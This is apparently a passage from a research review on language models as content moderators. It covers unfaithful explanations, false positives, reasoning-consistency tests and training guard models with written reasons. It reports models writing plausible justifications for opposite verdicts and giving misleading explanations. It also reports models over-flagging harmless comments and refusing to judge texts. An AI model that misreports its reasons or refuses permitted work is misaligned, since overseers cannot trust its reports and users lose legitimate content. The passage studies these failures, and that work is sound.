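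Models can also write a justification for a verdict that someone else has chosen. Veldanda gave five models invented decisions about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk, and asked them only for an explanation. Veldanda then asked the same models to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario. They produced these opposite explanations in 396 of 400 cases, and the other four failed because of technical errors. A plausible justification is therefore very weak evidence that the verdict is right.

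Explanations can still contain some information about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that earlier tests relied on planted cues or reasoning errors, both of which become rarer as models improve. A newer model might pass such tests without giving more faithful explanations. The researchers instead tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

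In their test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model predicts how the first will answer a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the score is one third.

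Mayne and colleagues ran the test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 7,000 pairs of questions. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent. But between 5.8 and 15.1 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictor models predicted wrongly when given them. The two smallest models in the reported comparison had the highest rates, 15.1 and 12.9 per cent. The rate was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

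One misleading explanation came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose whether a car should continue towards four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers on both sides are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although an observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue again.

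The explanations' predictive value comes more from reading any sensible argument for the answer than from the model's self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The five families' average scores, which had ranged from 30 to 36 per cent, fell only to between 28 and 33 per cent. This drop of about two to four points is the evidence that a model's own explanation contains information about its decisions that an outsider's does not.

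The results may also overstate how well this would work in moderation. Most of the questions listed a few features of a patient, an employee or a bank customer. Scores averaged 43 per cent on diabetes records but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas, which are closer to judgments about harm. Such an average gain could help a platform find rules that a model repeatedly misreads, but it offers little assurance about any one user's explanation.

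### Words and topics associated with harm

GPT-4's label for the question about racist remarks matched the question's topic better than its purpose. The harmless comments that models flag are further evidence that topics influence verdicts. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collected comments that human annotators had not labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. One that GPT-3.5 Turbo called toxic was just "Yes you are."

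The researchers first separated comments that contained offensive words from those that did not, using GPT-4o-mini to find the words. They then asked GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic, yes or no. The false-positive rates, calculated from their counts, were:

| Source of comments | With offensive words | Without offensive words |
|---|---|---|
| IsHate (several platforms) | 73% | 8% |
| SBIC (Reddit, Twitter and hate sites) | 36% | 7% |
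| Civil Comments (news sites) | 49% | 6% |

In every dataset, a harmless comment was at least five times as likely to be flagged if it contained offensive words. Most harmless comments contain no such words, though, so comments without them still made up 42 per cent of the false positives. Wang and colleagues describe this share as roughly half, but it depends on the threshold. When GPT-4o rated toxicity from 1 to 5, the share was 54 per cent at a threshold of 3 and 24 per cent at a threshold of 4.

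All eleven models tested on Civil Comments had a higher false-positive rate on comments with offensive words. Commercial models had lower rates than open ones, and larger models generally had lower rates than smaller ones from the same group.

To look for associations beyond single words, the researchers took false positives of fewer than ten words and asked the model that had flagged each one to imagine who wrote it and in what situation. They then measured whether a topic, such as politics, was closer in meaning to the imagined scene than to the original comment. The "topic amplification index" is the share of comments for which the scene was closer to the topic, minus the share for which it was further away. They also calculated this index for harmless comments that the model had classified correctly, and subtracted it from the index for the false positives.

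GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B all added the topics of debate, conspiracy and politics more often in their justifications for comments they had wrongly flagged. They added education less often for those comments, and the differences for racial groups were much weaker. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer false positives than the other two models, but its false positives were more strongly associated with particular topics.

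An imagined scene does not show what caused the verdict, since the model invents it afterwards in response to a different prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 5,000 harmless comments. They put a short introduction before each comment, changing only the topic and the speaker, and counted a rating of 4 or more as a flag. The false-positive rates were:

| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
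|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone" discussing "something" | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| A colleague discussing the workplace | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| A politician discussing politics | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| A Democrat discussing politics | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| A Republican discussing politics | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The comparison between the two parties is the cleanest because only the speaker's party changes. All three models flagged the same comments more often when a Republican was supposed to have written them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's flags rose from 49 with the neutral introduction to 107 with the Republican one, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 30 to 38. Political context therefore changed only a small share of the 5,000 verdicts. The politics and workplace rows are harder to interpret because the introduction changes both the kind of speaker and the topic.

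Wang and colleagues also asked for explanations of the false positives, and report that the answers were generic and followed a template. The explanation for the comment "Can you read?" was that someone had probably intended to belittle or mock another person's understanding. Such explanations would not help a moderator find out that a political association had influenced a verdict.

The prompt may have caused much of the repetition, though. The researchers told the models that the comment was toxic, asked them to describe its likely author, and included an example that began much as the models' answers did. They give no count of templated explanations, and they did not ask the models to argue that a comment was harmless. Their observation shows that a model can produce empty reasons on request, but not how often a moderator would receive them.

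### Safety training

Developers train chat models to avoid harmful output, and this training could make the models too likely to classify text as harmful. Wang and colleagues name this as a plausible cause of the false positives, along with an uneven mix of topics in the original training data, but they test neither explanation.

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked models only to judge texts and give reasons. Llama 3.1 8B refused on about 3 per cent of the texts, in one case answering that it could not generate toxic text. It had apparently treated the offensive content as a request to produce more.

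Matton and colleagues found that models' explanations on their social-bias task concealed the influence of safety measures. If the same happened in moderation, a model could flag a post out of general caution and then cite a specific rule as its reason.

The reasons models give for refusing other requests also look unreliable. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models mainly on Wikipedia articles and found refusals that cited length, content policy, misinformation or legal risk. Models gave these reasons inconsistently for similar content, and some cited policy violations in articles that generally follow encyclopedic standards. However, the models were refusing to process content, not labelling users' posts.

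Prompted models also failed to flag removed comments on sensitive subjects, which is evidence against a general tendency to flag. Zhan and colleagues suggested safety training as the reason, so researchers have used the same untested cause to explain both too many flags and too few. A direct test would give the same posts and policy to one model before and after safety training. Comparing commercial models with open ones is not a substitute, because they also differ in size, data and other training.

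### Rules that leave terms undefined

When a rule is vague, the model has to fill in part of it. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on false output, lists ambiguous prompts among the conditions that can trigger hallucinations. In moderation, the ambiguity often comes from the platform's policy.

*Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) tested models as moderators for independently run servers, each with its own rules. The researchers found that models may struggle to judge compliance when the only rule is something like "be good". One server's first rule was "Don't Be A Ballox", and a separate rule banned hate speech. A model decided that a post containing hate speech broke both rules, which the researchers gave as an example of good moderation. Most people would agree, but the first rule gives no standard for checking whether a post breaks it. Two models could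 reach opposite verdicts on a merely tactless post and both cite the rule.

An undefined term can also make a reasonable disagreement look like a mistake. Wang and colleagues asked models whether a comment was "toxic" without defining the word. One of the comments counted as a false positive for GPT-4 Turbo was "Silence would suit you better", which Civil Comments does not label toxic. That dataset defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that might discourage people from joining a conversation, and GPT-4 Turbo was arguably right by that definition.

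A related problem is that the IsHate annotators labelled hate speech, which includes attacks on protected groups, while GPT-4o had to judge toxicity. An ordinary insult can be toxic without being hate speech. Part of the 73 per cent false-positive rate on IsHate comments with offensive words may therefore come from this difference. Wang and colleagues consider the definitions similar enough to treat as one label.

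Detailed rules improved models' verdicts on Bluesky posts, but Majumdar and colleagues did not check whether the models' reasons also became more accurate.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that no written policy is enough for moderation, which also requires deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values. If so, clearer rules can remove some false reasoning steps but will leave cases where people dispute what the rule means. In those cases, a model that presents its interpretation as the rule's plain meaning misstates the policy, even if its verdict is acceptable.

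### Asking models to stand by their reasons

Mothilal and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to follow-up questions about its justification are consistent with that justification. Their standard, Argument-based Consistency, treats a justification as an argument whose reasons should support the verdict. It does not need a human label or an edited post.

The test has three stages:

1. **Justify.** The model decides whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons, which must not repeat one another and must together be sufficient.
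2. **Uphold the reasons.** The researchers show the model the text and its own list, and ask whether the verdict needs any further reason. They ask once about reasons found in the text and once about outside information.
3. **Uphold the stance.** If the verdict was "toxic", the model sees one of its reasons at a time and must say whether it needs another. If the verdict was "not toxic", it sees the list with one reason removed and must say whether something is missing.

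The model has no memory of its earlier answers, so each prompt includes the text and the relevant reasons.

The third stage treats the two verdicts differently because one violation is enough to make a text toxic. If a post contains both a slur and a threat, either one justifies the label. A post is harmless only if it contains no slur, no threat and no other violation, so skipping any of those checks means the post could still be harmful.

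Llama 3.1 8B failed this stage on a text that denied Muslims the right to religious freedom. The prompt included the model's earlier reason, that the text implied a whole group lacked a basic human right. Its answer was that another reason was needed, and it added that the text compared Islam with satanism and Nazism. The second reason was relevant, but the first was already enough under the researchers' standard.

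Six metrics turn these answers into scores between 0 and 1. Most of them start from the model's confidence in a sentence, which is an average of the probabilities it gave to the words, with more weight on words that matter to the meaning. (The average is geometric, so one very unlikely word lowers it sharply.) The metrics are:

- **Strength of support:** how confident the reasons are and how closely they relate to the text, with confidence counting for 80 per cent.
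- **Diversity of support:** how much confidently stated reasons differ from one another.
- **Unused internal information:** how confident and new any further reasons from the text are. A low score is better.
- **Unused external information:** the same for reasons from outside the text. A low score is better.
- **Reason sufficiency:** how confidently the model accepts that one reason is enough for "toxic", reduced if it goes on to add new ones.
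- **Reason necessity:** how confidently the model notices that a reason for "not toxic" is missing, and how well it restores it.

Mothilal and colleagues tested three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Ministral 8B. They took 1,024 texts from each of five datasets: Civil Comments, HateXplain, RealToxicityPrompts, Implicit Toxicity and ToxiGen. The texts included news-site comments, social media posts and machine-written passages, and the researchers selected mainly toxic ones. The averages over the five datasets were:

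| | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Diversity of support | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Unused internal information | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Unused external information | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Reason sufficiency | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Reason necessity | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

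The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the strongest and most varied reasons. Its scores for unused information appear to be the worst, but they cover only the few texts for which it gave further reasons. It rated its full list of reasons sufficient about 89 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset and the question. Llama 8B rated its list sufficient for roughly half of the texts when asked about reasons in the text itself, but it added more reasons at least 80 per cent of the time. Ministral almost never rated its own list sufficient.

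All four models did poorly when the researchers asked about individual reasons. Llama 70B rated one reason as enough for "toxic" in only 8 to 30 per cent of cases, compared with 73 to 81 per cent for Llama 8B. Llama 8B still scored only 0.36 for sufficiency because it often rated a reason as sufficient and then added others with high confidence. When the researchers removed a reason for "not toxic", Llama 70B identified a gap in at most 9 per cent of cases.

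Ministral's higher score for necessity is misleading because the model tended to answer that more reasons were needed regardless of the verdict, which is the desired answer when a reason is missing. Its score for HateXplain also rests on just two texts that it had classified as non-toxic. When asked whether one reason was enough, Ministral and Llama 3B gave an irrelevant decision, such as repeating that the text was toxic, in more than half of the cases in every dataset.

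Mothilal and colleagues conclude that models produce plausible explanations but fail to understand how individual reasons relate to a verdict. The smaller models' irrelevant answers support this. The evidence against Llama 70B is weaker because the first prompt called for reasons that did not repeat one another and were sufficient together. This can be read as a request for reasons that each supply part of the case, in which case it is sensible to answer that one reason is not enough. Some reasons, such as an aggressive tone, may also not make a text toxic on their own. And if two reasons for "not toxic" overlap, the remaining reasons can still be sufficient after one of the two is removed.

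The test also measures only whether the reasons are consistent with one another, not whether they are true. One text described the idea of science as a male endeavour as "scientifically sound", and Ministral wrongly called it non-toxic. One of Ministral's reasons was that the text offered a historical perspective on science, but the text offers none. When asked whether the argument needed anything else, Ministral repeated this claim in different words. The claim is hallucinated and directly supports the wrong verdict, but comparing the reasons will not expose it because they agree.

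### Counts of invented facts and misquoted rules

None of these experiments measures how many steps in moderation justifications misstate the post or the policy. Such counts are scarce, partly because someone has to check each statement separately, which takes more work than rating a whole explanation.

For *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations of hate-speech verdicts from a system that used either Claude or Llama-based models. On a five-point scale, explanations in English and French scored around 4 or higher for both content and fluency, and those in Greek scored lower. Explanations of wrong verdicts scored lower for content but were still acceptably fluent. Some annotators said that explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was, which matches the system's tendency to flag too much. An exaggeration can be a false statement about the post, but the ratings do not show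 how many explanations contained one.

Errors in the text around a verdict do not always affect the verdict. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* reports that Llama 3 sometimes added fragments of Python code or repeated phrases to its moderation output, but its compliance scores remained coherent and in line with the rules. It is more serious when a model bases its verdict on a misreading of the post or the rule, as Ministral did in its answer about science.

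The closest count comes from law, where *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) had a law graduate check the laws and court precedents that models cited in written exam answers. The models hallucinated 14.8 per cent of the laws they cited and 66.9 per cent of the precedents. The rate varied by subject and reached 41.4 per cent for the Code of Criminal Procedure, which the models cited least often.

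Prompts that included both examples and legal material produced fewer false citations than prompts without the legal material. Even then, the share of false citations was 5.1 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, 10.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 22.8 per cent for o3, the newest of the three models and the only one trained specifically to reason at length.

These figures are not an estimate for content moderation, where the prompt usually contains the policy, so a model has less need to invent a rule than an exam candidate who has to recall laws and cases. The risk is probably greater when a model refers to something outside the prompt, such as a platform's earlier decisions or the criminal law on hate speech. The exam researchers could check whether a law or precedent existed, but a moderation study would also have to check for subtler errors, such as a real rule with an exception left out, or an accurate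 quotation from a post with the wrong intention attributed to its author.

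## Training experiments: does written reasoning improve the verdict?

A platform could tolerate some faulty reasons if writing them made the verdicts more accurate. To test this, researchers have trained similar models with and without written reasons. On standard English tests, models trained on labels alone usually score about as well as those trained with reasons. Reasons have helped when the test posts were in another language or the policy was unfamiliar. In one experiment, the benefit remained even when the trained model gave its verdict without writing reasons first.

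Most of this evidence comes from chatbot guard models. The main exception is an early experiment on Chinese texts.

### GPT-4's reasons as training material

Ma and colleagues began with more than 10,000 Chinese texts from business sources and public datasets. They grouped texts with similar meanings and kept one from each group, which left 1,450 in each of six categories: political harm, pornography, violence, discrimination or insult, gambling, and harmless. They used 1,200 texts from each category for training and 250 for testing, for totals of 7,200 and 1,500.

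GPT-4 wrote the reasons without seeing the human labels, as a precaution against invented analyses. It had to reach a label through its own analysis, so a wrong label was a sign that the analysis might be wrong too.

This safeguard is weaker on a second try because the new prompt states that GPT-4's first label was incorrect. Ma and colleagues allowed only one retry, reasoning that more retries could produce more hallucinations.

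They fine-tuned two chat models from the Chinese company Baichuan on four versions of the data:

- **Setting A** kept all of GPT-4's analyses and labels, right or wrong.
- **Setting B** discarded the examples that GPT-4 had labelled wrongly.
- **Setting C** had GPT-4 recheck its wrong answers once and kept the new answers.
- **Setting D** had GPT-4 recheck its wrong answers, then discarded those that were still wrong.

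The average F1 scores on the Chinese test texts, in per cent, were:

| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.3 | 49.5 |
| Setting A | 71.5 | 71.8 |
| Setting B | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| Setting C | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| Setting D | 76.8 | 76.9 |

With the same instructions and no fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored 62.2 and GPT-4 scored 72.3. Both scores may be slightly too high, because Ma and colleagues counted a harmful text as detected if OpenAI's content filter blocked the response.

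In setting A, the small models learned to imitate GPT-4, including its mistakes. GPT-4 found 51.6 per cent of the politically harmful texts, and so did the 7-billion-parameter model trained on its unfiltered answers. Setting D raised that figure to 68.4 per cent. The small models probably overtook GPT-4 because of the filtering and rechecking, the only steps in which human labels affected the training data.

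Ma and colleagues' tables of F1 scores include no model trained on the human labels alone, so they don't show whether reasons improved the verdicts on Chinese texts. The researchers compared training with and without reasons on out-of-distribution data, using 1,000 English posts each from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The 13-billion-parameter model trained only on labels put all of these posts in the same category.

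Models trained with reasons coped much better with the change of language, though GPT-4 stayed ahead of all of them. The F1 scores were:

| | Reddit | Twitter | 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, setting A | 82.0 | 84.7 | 89.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, setting D | 81.0 | 82.6 | 86.3 |

The corrections that raised scores on Chinese texts slightly lowered them on English ones. Setting D scored 1.0 to 3.1 points below setting A on all three sites with both model sizes. The human labels may have taught the models the standards of the Chinese dataset, which the English annotators did not share.

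Some mistakes suggest that the label-only model judged posts by their topic. It labeled two harmlessLY worded texts as "discrimination or insult": a sentence praising the language skills of Malaysian Indians in Singapore and a report on a swimming race that mentioned a Black competitor. The model trained with reasons labeled both harmless. But a model that gives every English post the same label may simply have been trained for too long on too few examples. Ma and colleagues blame overfitting, but they report no runs with less training.

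The fine-tuned models did about as well when they wrote no reasons. On the Chinese texts, the 7-billion-parameter model from setting B scored 74.4 when asked only for a label, compared with 76.3 when it also wrote reasons. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 76.8 with only a label and 76.2 with reasons. On the English posts, the models scored higher without writing reasons in five of six comparisons. The reasons therefore seem to have helped as training material, but the models did not need to write them out to reach their verdicts.

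Before fine-tuning, writing reasons before the verdict raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 27.0 to 45.3 but lowered the larger model's from 64.1 to 49.5.

Ma and colleagues state that hallucinations are common in the analyses GPT models write and can lead to wrong labels, but they do not measure how often this happens. GPT-4's category differed from the human one for about 22 per cent of the test texts. Some of those differences may have come from hallucinated steps and others from a different reading of the category. Because the filter checked only labels, the improvement from setting A to setting D shows the value of removing wrong labels, not of removing hallucinations.

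### Reasons written to match known labels

In *GuardReasoner*, by contrast, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) showed the correct labels to the model that wrote the reasons. Their guard model, also called GuardReasoner, judges whether a prompt to a chatbot is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses the request. They gave GPT-4o labelled examples from four public datasets and asked for the steps leading to the labels. This produced about 127,500 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps.

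This method supplies reasons for every example but does not flag the bad ones. Veldanda's experiment with opposite decisions suggests that GPT-4o can write a plausible argument for a wrong label as easily as for a right one.

The researchers first train Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters to reproduce the reasons and labels. Each trained model then answers every training example several times, and the researchers keep the examples it gets right only some of the time. For each of these, they pair a right answer with a wrong one and train the model to make the right answer and its reasons more likely relative to the wrong one (direct preference optimisation). Each example has a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, with higher weights for those the model usually gets wrong.

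The largest version had an average F1 of 84.1 across the three tasks. GPT-4o scored 78.6 when told to reason first, and Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model as the largest GuardReasoner, scored 63.3. Liu, Gao and colleagues also trained versions without reasons:

| Training data | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from one dataset | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels from all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
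| Labels and reasons | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Labels and reasons, then preference training | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

Models trained on the same four datasets scored 6 to 16 points higher when the training data included written reasons, but the label-only results look suspicious. Adding three datasets to the label-only training lowered the largest model's average by 11 points and its F1 for recognising refusals from 87.7 to 56.6. More labelled examples should not make a model that much worse at such a simple task, so a problem with the data mix or the training may account for part of the gap.

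Liu, Gao and colleagues also report that explanations can help annotators find wrong labels. Three annotators re-examined cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the original label, and they could see its verdict and explanation. After their corrections, the largest model's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. The new score is a poor measure of accuracy because the annotators reviewed only the model's apparent mistakes and read its arguments as they worked. Some of the original labels may well have been wrong, but a fair check would also have covered cases where the model and the label agreed.

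### Removing only the reasons

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran a cleaner test on the public GuardReasoner data, which contained 127,465 examples. Na trained each model once to write the reasons and then the verdict, and once to write only the verdict. The examples, training method and single pass through the data stayed the same. Na repeated each run with three random seeds and reported the average F1 over the three tasks:

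| Model | With reasons | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1.24 billion parameters) | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 (220 million parameters) | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (395 million parameters) | – | 82.90 |

Llama's scores with and without written reasons differed by 0.07 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Written reasons lowered T5's score by seven points. During training, T5 always continues from correct reasons, but in use it has to continue from its own, so early mistakes can affect everything that follows. Na thinks this probably caused the drop and gives the T5 result less weight.

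Na's label-only Llama scored almost seven points higher than the one Liu, Gao and colleagues trained from the same base model on essentially the same data. This strengthens the suspicion that their baseline was too weak. The released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 82.05 in Na's test, so its two stages of training together added only about 0.6 points over training on labels alone.

The result may not hold for larger models, because Na did not train an 8-billion-parameter model on labels alone. The training also differed, with Liu, Gao and colleagues updating all of the weights over three passes and Na using LoRA for one pass.

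The trained ModernBERT-large, which Na calls LeanGuard, scored highest even though it is an encoder and cannot write reasons. It also differs from Llama in design and has newer pretraining, so its lead does not show that leaving out reasons improves accuracy. Na concludes only that a small encoder can be sufficient.

Other comparisons between finished guard models also show no reliable advantage for reasoning. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested many of them on text prompts. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which gives labels without reasons, had an F1 of 84.3 in its looser setting and 76.4 in its stricter one. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 80.8, and the researchers' own 3-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 83.8. The 7.9-point difference between Qwen3Guard's two thresholds was larger than the gap between the best models.

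### Whether the verdict comes first

Na argues that written reasons have little effect on the verdict because it is already settled before the model writes them. The reasons depend only on the input, so they cannot add information about it, but they could still make the verdict easier to compute, as working on paper helps with long multiplication.

Na tested for this in two ways. In the first, the reasoning model wrote new reasons for the same input several times. A majority vote over the new answers changed only 5.08 per cent of verdicts.

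The second used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Na trained it on the activity at the moment of the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the beginning of the reasoning and at the verdict.

Neither result is conclusive. Stable verdicts do not show that the reasons are unnecessary, since someone who is good at long multiplication gets the same answer every time but still needs the working. Re-sampling also compares only verdicts that follow written reasons, so it does not show what verdict the model would give without them. The probe suggests that information about harm is present early on, but a flat average could hide increases in the model's confidence in some cases and decreases in others. The equal scores of the two Llama models are better evidence that reasons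 add little on these tests.

Na also tested how wrong training labels affect LeanGuard, which matters to platforms because moderators' records contain many of them. Corrupting 30 per cent of the labels lowered LeanGuard's F1 from 83.0 to 80.6. But Na changed labels at random, whereas moderators may repeat the same mistake. Na also did not train a reasoning model on the corrupted labels, so the test does not show which type of model is less affected.

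### Images

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) extended the comparison to images. Na trained ResponseGuard, a label-only model with 2 billion parameters, on the same 123,093 examples as GuardReasoner-VL, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters, but without the written reasons. The two models also differ in size and base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

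ResponseGuard was slightly better than the reasoning model at recognising harmful replies, with an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6. The reasoning model was better at recognising harmful prompts, with an F1 of 78.7 against 75.9. Most of that lead came from two sets of prompts with images, where it was four to five points ahead. On text prompts it led by one point.

Re-sampling the reasoning model's answers changed 2.5 per cent of its verdicts on text and 7.8 per cent on images. The length of its reasoning had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.03).

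Na suspects that the image encoders, which neither team adjusted during training, cause the problem with images. This could explain why both models did worse on images than on text, but not why the reasoning model did better than ResponseGuard. When it gave its verdict, the reasoning model directed only about 6 per cent of its attention to the image, so it probably was not examining the image closely while reasoning. Its lead could also come from differences between the base models.

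### Why Ma's and Na's results differ

Training on labels alone failed badly in Ma and colleagues' experiment but worked as well as training with reasons in Na's. The two experiments differ in so many ways that both results can be right.

Na had almost 18 times as much training data as Ma and colleagues, and the model in Na's main comparison was about a tenth the size of their label-only model. A large network can memorise a few thousand labels without learning a rule that works on other data, and written reasons give it more to learn from in each example. Na also trained LeanGuard on a quarter of the data, and it scored 81.4, but that quarter was about 32,000 examples, more than four times Ma and colleagues' training set.

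Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested smaller amounts of training data. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model performed as well after training on 5,000 examples with reasons as after training on the full dataset (an F1 of 0.842 against 0.841). They conclude that reasoning models need less data. But the label-only model in their main comparison was trained on the full dataset, so it is unclear how well a label-only model would have performed with 5,000 examples.

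The change of language may matter even more. Ma and colleagues trained on Chinese and tested on English, and the collapse happened only in English. Na's tests don't switch languages, and several use the same collections as the training data. Training on reasons could teach a model something about insults that carries over to another language, while training on labels lets it rely on Chinese words and topics. To test this, researchers would have to train Na's models in one language and test them in another.

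The effect of written reasons also depends on the model's architecture. Among Na's models, reasons made no difference to Llama's performance and greatly harmed T5's. Ma and colleagues trained Baichuan models to generate labels as text, while LeanGuard has separate outputs that can only choose between fixed answers.

The last difference is the difficulty of the decision. Na points out that judging whether a prompt is harmful usually takes a single short step. On the test data, a single linear boundary in the encoder's internal representation already separated harmful from harmless inputs well (an AUC of 0.926). Na expects reasons to be more useful for policies with several conditions, or for decisions that require looking something up. Ma and colleagues' categories were no more complex than Na's, so difficulty does not explain the collapse they saw.

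### Unfamiliar policies

The best evidence that written reasons can improve verdicts comes from Sreedhar and colleagues' tests on policies that the model had not seen in training. They trained the same Llama 3.1 model with and without reasons written by DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. They also trained a version with reasons in half of the examples, using a marker to indicate whether the model should write any.

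Besides standard safety tests, they used two sets of custom policies. DynaGuardrail covers rules such as a ban on financial advice and overlaps with the training categories. CoSA contains rules for particular settings, some of which contradict the training data by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. The F1 scores were:

| Training and use | Standard tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
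|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Full reasons | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| One-sentence reasons | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 |
| Mixture, answering without reasons | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 |
| Mixture, answering with reasons | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 |

Written reasoning raised scores by about one point on the standard tests and six points on CoSA. A reasoning model's CoSA scores varied by about two points between repeated runs, so the six-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

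Training on labels alone did not improve on the untrained Llama model's CoSA score of 0.822. Mishra and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tend to keep to the labels they learned. Writing out how the new rule applies may reduce that tendency.

Ma and colleagues' finding that a model does not need to write reasons when in use held only partly for the model trained on the mixture. This model scored the same on the standard tests with or without reasons, but it was three points more accurate on CoSA when it wrote them. One-sentence reasons were enough for the standard tests but lost most of the gain on CoSA. A platform could therefore train a model on reasons, have it output only labels while the policy stays the same, and turn the reasons on when the policy changes.

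Adding training conversations whose system instructions limit them to certain topics raised the reasoning model's CoSA score further, from 0.862 to 0.909. The researchers don't report results for a label-only model trained with the same extra data, which might also have learned to follow new rules from these conversations.

DeepSeek-R1 had access to the true labels when it wrote the reasons. Sreedhar and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found that the reasons often mentioned the label they were supposed to reach. They filtered out such cases, along with repetitive or long-winded ones, but acknowledge that they did not thoroughly check whether the remaining reasons were correct. Reasons can therefore raise accuracy on new policies without anyone knowing how many of the reasons contain hallucinated steps.

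Ma and colleagues also saw hints of a benefit in categories absent from their training data. When their fine-tuned model wrote reasons, its score rose from 66 to 80 for disclosures of private information and from 86 to 93 for illegal suggestions. The score did not change for internet fraud. It fell from 86 to 73 for discrimination and insults, a category the model had trained on. All the model's scores in this test are close to multiples of one fifteenth, so there may have been very few examples per category.

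Researchers have proposed other ways to make reasoning useful in unfamiliar cases. *CARO* (2026) trains a model on reasons that compare each post with similar past cases. *RSafe* (2025) trains a guard model to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Its developers expect this to help with new categories of harm and with users who try to evade the guard.

### Long texts and changing rules

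Written reasoning might also help a model moderate long texts. In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to moderate the reasoning that other models write before answering a question. This reasoning can exceed 3,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and it can contain dangerous instructions in the middle even if it ends with a refusal.

One 3-billion-parameter model goes through the text step by step before giving a verdict. After training on 7,000 examples, it had an F1 of 91.8 on texts from open models and 81.4 on texts from commercial models, which its training data did not include. With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 87.8 and 80.2.

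Li and colleagues did not train a version that gives only labels, so they cannot show how much of this performance comes from the analysis. But when they removed the analysis procedure from the prompt of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, its performance fell.

Replacing a standard Llama Guard prompt with a structured one raised the scores of GPT-4o, Qwen and Mistral by 8 to 15 points, but lowered Gemma's by 8 points on texts from open models and 23 points on texts from commercial ones. The structured prompt also defined harm differently, which could have caused part of these changes.

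Unlike most teams, Li and colleagues checked whether their model's analyses were right, by having human reviewers read 200 of them. Of the 120 analyses of harmful or potentially harmful texts, 89.2 per cent identified evidence supporting the correct verdict. The reviewers found no false claims of risk in the 80 analyses of safe texts. These figures may miss some hallucinated steps, because an analysis can point to the right evidence and still misstate something else.

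Reasoning does not always help a prompted model, even when the policy is complicated. *GMP*, the benchmark with changing rules and posts that break several of them at once, tested GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.1 with "thinking mode" on and off. On one of its two tasks, thinking lowered almost all of the main scores for both models. On the other, it helped slightly and inconsistently. The paper suggests that the models overthought and strayed from the literal rules, but it did not test this explanation.

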